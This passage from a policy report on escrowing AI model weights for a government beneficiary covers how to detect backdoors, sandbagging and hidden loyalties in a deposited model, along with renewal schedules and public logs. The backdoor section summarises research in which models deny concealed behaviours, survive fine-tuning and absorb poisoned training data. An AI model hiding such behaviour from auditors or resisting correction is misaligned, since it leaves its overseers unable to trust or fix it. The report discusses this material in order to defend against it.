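Haselhorst and colleagues instead compare the suspect model with a clean model trained to reproduce the suspect's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to the trigger, so the two should differ most on prompts that contain or nearly match the trigger. On a model built like those in *Sleeper Agents*, prompts containing the trigger differed from ordinary ones by about 15 standard deviations, and prompts that nearly matched it differed by about 6.

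The method also worked on a sandbagging model, but the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers among the 518 they tested. If the trigger were a meaningless string known only to the depositor, an ordinary set of prompts might contain nothing close to it.

An inspector can also look for hidden behaviour by questioning the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each hide one of 14 behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. When the investigator used only ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

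Access to the models' internals helped less. It raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour and given the weaker training against confessing. It made almost no difference on models trained on examples of the behaviour. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a newer one would probably do better. Cruder sabotage is also easier to find. Anthropic reports that, in a separate test, a person working with an auditing agent identified three overt saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models.

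A backdoor may also share components with the model's normal functions. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1 to 24 billion weights that switch language when the input contains a trigger. Of the ten attention heads (small units that relate words to one another) most involved in responding to the trigger, three to six were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. Removing such a backdoor could therefore damage the model's ordinary use of language.

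### What could a beneficiary do about it?

| Remedy | When it helps | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests under the beneficiary's own conditions | Before sealing and after opening | About a day of server time for ten conditions | Triggers that nobody thought to try |
| Inspection by a trusted team | Before sealing and after opening | Weeks of expert work and a larger guarded room | Backdoors unlike those the tools were built to find |
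| Fine-tuning (brief further training) | Mainly after opening | Chips, training software and correct examples | Backdoors that survive training |
| Penalties for the depositor | Before sealing, as a deterrent | Money set aside for years | Sabotage the depositor expects to get away with |
| Deposits from rival developers | After opening | Chips to run a second model | Flaws that both models share |

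Testing under the beneficiary's own conditions is the cheapest method, and any acceptance test should include it. The model would attempt the same tasks first in neutral English, and then in the beneficiary's languages, with its ministries' names, without a system prompt, and with dates up to ten years ahead. Some prompts should tell the model that the supplier has cut off access. With about 650 tasks per condition, the beneficiary could detect a five-point drop in the score. Testing ten conditions and the neutral version would take 7,150 runs. With ten comparisons, a model without a backdoor or hidden weakness could easily fail one by chance, so the beneficiary should repeat any failed comparison with new tasks.

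Such tests work best on triggers that the beneficiary would set off often. If one in 1,000 realistic requests contains the trigger, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including it at least once. Someone would still have to notice the harm, which is easy if the model refuses to answer but difficult if it writes code with a subtle flaw.

The trusted team could work in the guarded room before sealing, but it would need to see the model's internal values and perhaps train copies of it, which exposes much more than a row of lights. The depositor could reduce the risk by approving each member of the team and allowing only a short written verdict to leave the room. The depositor should also bring an earlier version of the model for comparison. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that comparing a model's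 internal values before and after narrow training can reveal what the training was about. The trace would be fainter if the depositor had planted the backdoor much earlier or mixed it into broad training.

Once the deposit is opened, the beneficiary can inspect the model for as long as it likes, but by then it may already depend on the model. It could still install a monitor to detect misbehaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites research in which a simple detector used a test model's internal activations to predict when the model was about to misbehave. The detector achieved an AUC above 0.99 and did not require knowledge of the trigger.

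Fine-tuning is the best remedy for suppressed ability, judging by the British game. The beneficiary should prepare correct examples for every important type of task in advance, and the deposit should include software that can train the model as well as run it. *Sleeper Agents* showed that fine-tuning is much less reliable against backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a developer can rebuild any neural network, at about the same size, so that the standard training method never changes it. A model that did not respond to training at all would at least look suspicious, and the inspectors could check for this in the room. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning activates the backdoor, so the beneficiary should keep the original weights and repeat its tests after any training.

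The less likely a depositor thinks it is to be caught, the larger the penalty needed to deter sabotage. If sabotage is worth $500 million to the depositor, and it sees a 10% chance that anyone will discover and prove it, the penalty would have to exceed $5 billion. That money would be hard to collect during a dispute serious enough to open the deposit, so a neutral party should hold it from the start. The published root would prove that the flawed file came from the depositor, but not that the flaw was deliberate. The agreement could make the depositor pay either way, but an honest developer could then be penalized for a backdoor that an outsider planted by slipping 250 poisoned documents into the training data.

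With deposits from two rival developers, the beneficiary could have each model review the other's most important work, such as code for a power grid. If each deposit independently had a 10% chance of being sabotaged, the chance that both were would be 1%. But the risks may not be independent. Rival developers train on many of the same web pages, so one set of poisoned documents could reach both models. Two American developers would also be subject to the same government. The beneficiary can also download a large open-weight model from another country before any cut-off and have it do some of the reviewing.

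## How quickly does a sealed model lose its value, and how can it be renewed?

A deposit can pass every test and still be a poor substitute for the live service a year later, because its weights stay the same while other models improve. Each month the sealed copy falls further behind the developer's current service, so the beneficiary would lose more ability in a cut-off. Open-weight models improve too, and once one is as good as the sealed copy, the beneficiary no longer needs the deposit to reach that level.

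### Five months in one model family

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5.1 was available from AWS 84 days later, on 1 September (AWS, 2026), and Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after that, on 9 November. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Fable 5 scored about 162. *The Epoch Brief* put Fable 5.1 at 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) and reported a record 174 for Fable 5.2 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

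The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, or about six points every five months. The Fable family gained nearly twelve in five months. One family over five months is weak evidence that the trend has sped up, and the 90% range for Fable 5 alone runs from 159 to 166. Still, a deposit of Fable 5 would have been well out of date by December.

How much a beneficiary would lose by holding an older model depends on the task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on a test of remote knowledge work, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Their scores on a test of operating a computer were much closer, at 89.3% and 83.5%. Fable 5.2 also produces text up to 30% faster and costs a fifth less per token, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

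Public releases don't show how far ahead a developer is. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected users, and Google let partners use Gemini 4 Argon 13 days before the public could. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI hold internal models far more powerful than their public ones. An agreement can cover any model that outside customers use, but a beneficiary has almost no way to check a promise about models that never leave the company.

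### How long until a free model catches up?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in cybersecurity in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched leading closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April.

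By September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had come close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, scoring 160 to its 165 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks without human help, an ability that Anthropic had first announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months before.

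The gap between open and closed models in general ability tends to be shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists average lags of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, although open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can finish. In that data, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

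*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days an open model takes to match a score first reached by a public closed model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, took 64 days to match Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, took 175 days to match Fable 5. A deposit would therefore stay useful much longer for a government that refuses to run Chinese models. Public scores may also overstate how capable open models are if their developers train with the tests in mind, so a beneficiary should measure the lag on its own unpublished tasks.

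### The renewal rule

Suppose the depositor seals a new model every *R* months, on the day the model enters service, and inspectors take *D* months to check each one. The beneficiary relies on the old deposit until the new one passes, by which time the old model is *R* + *D* months old. If free models catch up after *L* months, the deposit stays ahead of them the whole time only if

*R* + *D* < *L*.

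When the rule fails, the deposit is ahead for a fraction (*L* − *D*)/*R* of the time. If checking takes longer than the lag, it is never ahead. The table applies this formula to AISI's range of four to seven months.

| Renewal | Checking time | Model's age when replaced | Time ahead if *L* is 4 months | Time ahead if *L* is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 month | 13 months | 25% | 50% |
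| Yearly | 3 months | 15 months | 8% | 33% |
| Quarterly | 2 weeks | 3.5 months | 100% | 100% |
| Quarterly | 1 month | 4 months | 100%, with no margin | 100% |
| Quarterly | 3 months | 6 months | 33% | 100% |

Yearly renewal fails however fast the inspectors work, because twelve months is longer than even a seven-month lag. Quarterly renewal leaves almost four months for checking if the lag is seven months, but less than one month if the lag is four.

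Renewing the deposit at every release might still not have kept it ahead in general ability in 2026. If Anthropic had sealed each Fable model on its release date and inspectors had taken 30 days to check each one, Fable 5.1 would have been the current deposit from 1 October to 9 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with it on 4 November, so the deposit would have led for 34 of those 69 days.

The beneficiary can have access to the newest model even when checks are slow. The depositor can deliver the ciphertext on the release date, and the custodians can keep the last verified deposit alongside it. In an emergency, the beneficiary could then choose between the older, verified model and a newer one whose checks are unfinished.

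### Reasons to keep an old deposit

A government that has built software on one model may need that exact model more than a better one, because its staff will have fitted their prompts and tests to that model's behavior. Under *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and after that their requests fail. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year, until 5 August 2026. Fable 5 will stay in service until at least 9 June 2027. A beneficiary that has opened a deposit can run the same version for as long as its chips last. The custodians should therefore keep any version that the beneficiary's software still depends on, which takes only a terabyte or two of storage.

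The open-weight lag could also grow suddenly. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A future ban, or a decision by a few Chinese companies to stop publishing weights, could keep open-weight models close to their present level. Even an old deposit might then stay ahead of them for years.

Like the sealed model, the beneficiary's chips don't improve. A newer model may need more memory than the chips have, but a deposited model that suits them will keep running.

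A model's age matters most in competitive work. A model that translates tax letters well in 2026 will translate them equally well in 2029, although without a search tool it won't know about events after its training data ends. For Fable 5, that date is January 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. In network defence, however, attackers can download models newer than the sealed one. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes into working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

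### The comparison with a nuclear fuel reserve

States already keep reserves in case a supplier refuses to deliver. The IAEA has held low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019 so that a country can still fuel a reactor if its usual supply fails for political reasons. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a reactor designed for the fuel will get as much heat from it after ten years in storage, even if other countries have developed better fuels by then. Inspectors mainly have to confirm that the cylinders are still there and undamaged.

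Such a reserve needs the supplier's cooperation only once, when it delivers the fuel, whereas a model deposit needs it several times a year. A depositor that is moving towards a cut-off can therefore let the deposit become outdated without tampering with a seal. One advantage of the model is that running it does not use it up.

### What should trigger a renewal?

Fixed quarterly renewal dates are easy to enforce, but a model released a week after one would stay out of escrow for nearly three months. To avoid this delay, the agreement could require the depositor to deliver a new ciphertext within 14 days of first serving a model better than the sealed one to any outside customer, including a trusted partner. If three months pass without such a release, the depositor would sign a statement that it has served no better model.

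The duty should not depend on a product name. In October 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 169 on Epoch AI's index, three points above Fable 5.1, so an agreement that covered only Fable would have missed the company's best-scoring public model. Covering every release would be excessive, since Anthropic put out about a dozen models in the first eleven months of 2026. The index is too imprecise to settle a dispute over three points. An agreement might instead count a model as "better" if the depositor advertises it as its most capable, or if it beats the sealed model by five points on a private set of tasks.

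### A public log of served versions

The depositor can make missed renewals visible by recording every model it serves in an append-only public log. Each signed entry would contain the product name, the plaintext root, the number format, the date of first use, the type of customer and the hash of the previous entry. If the depositor removed entry 7, the hash in entry 8 would no longer match the entry before it, and the depositor would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the gap. Anyone who had saved a recent hash would notice. Beneficiaries should compare their saved hashes in case the depositor shows different logs to different people.

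Only evidence from outside the log, such as a product announcement with no matching entry, can show that the depositor omitted an entry. If the live service signs each reply together with the model's root, one reply with a root that isn't in the log would prove the omission. Web browsers such as Chrome similarly reject new website certificates that come without proof of an entry in public logs.

Anthropic already publishes each model's name, status and earliest retirement date. A root beside each name would supply most of what a beneficiary needs.

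### Depositing only what has changed

Some updates don't change the model's weights. For example, after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic updated its biology safeguards to reduce false alarms. If an update changes only separate classifiers, the depositor could deliver just the new classifier files.

The hash tree makes this easy to check. Suppose 1,000 of about a million pieces change and the rest keep their contents and salts. The depositor can prove that the old and new roots cover the same data everywhere else by supplying at most 20 hashes for each changed piece, a total of at most 640 kilobytes.

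Retraining usually changes almost every weight a little, and therefore almost every piece. The exception is a low-rank adapter, which stores the change to a large table as the product of two thin ones. The change to a table of 8,192 × 8,192 weights has 67 million numbers, but two tables of 8,192 × 16 hold only 262,144, or 0.4% as many. This works only if the developer trained the update in that form. Losing one file in a series of such updates can also spoil every later version, so the depositor should still make a complete deposit about once a year.

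When an update changes the weights, inspectors should repeat the acceptance test and the tests under the beneficiary's own conditions, even if the update file is small, because a brief retraining is enough to plant a backdoor.

### The cost of checking again

A full check might take five weeks if inspectors did each step in turn: two weeks to compare the deposit with the live service through undisclosed accounts, two for a trusted team to look for hidden behaviour, and one for the acceptance test and sealing. Doing the first two steps at the same time would cut this to three weeks, which would just fit quarterly renewal with a four-month lag. An update that leaves the weights unchanged might need only two or three days.

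The hardware is affordable, since shredding a $400,000 server after each of four test runs would cost $1.6 million a year. Suitable people are harder to find. Each renewal would need 750 new tasks that take two hours each to write and check, so for four renewals a year the beneficiaries would need 6,000 hours of expert work, or three to four full-time staff. The custodians would also have to meet four times a year, as often as the people who guard the internet's root key.

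Changes to the live service can also disrupt the checks. Anthropic's newer models reject any request that sets a temperature other than the default. Methods that compare the model's top choice at each step therefore can't use the ordinary public service. The depositor could give inspectors a special connection, but would then know which requests came from inspectors.

### If the depositor quietly stops updating

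If a depositor failed to deposit a new model, the custodians would be the first to know, because no new ciphertext would arrive. A major public release would be hard to hide from anyone else, since customers see the new model's name and Epoch AI had a score for Fable 5.2 within two days of its release.

A change to the model is harder to spot when its name stays the same. At each renewal, the beneficiary could save a few hundred replies from the live service, then repeat the undisclosed-account audit every month and compare the new replies with the saved ones. A clear difference with no new log entry would justify an inquiry. If the company keeps the better model for internal use, only its employees or on-site inspectors could expose it.

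A remedy has to work quickly, because the deposited model could lose its lead during a year of arbitration. The neutral party that holds the depositor's penalty money could pay the beneficiary a fixed sum for every week that a renewal is late. As evidence, it would need only a log entry for the new model and the lack of a receipt from the custodians. The beneficiary could also suspend its own obligations, such as limits on its AI programme, but rebuilding a programme would take years. Treating a long lapse in renewals as grounds for opening the existing deposit would be a stronger deterrent.

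Penalties cannot produce the missing model, and the developer may not be free to deliver it. An order like the one in June 2026 could bar a company from exporting a new version while leaving the old deposit in place, so the agreement should bind the developer's government too. A missed renewal may also be the first sign of a wider cut-off. A beneficiary that notices within two weeks may still have time to download the best open-weight model and move its most important software to it before access ends.
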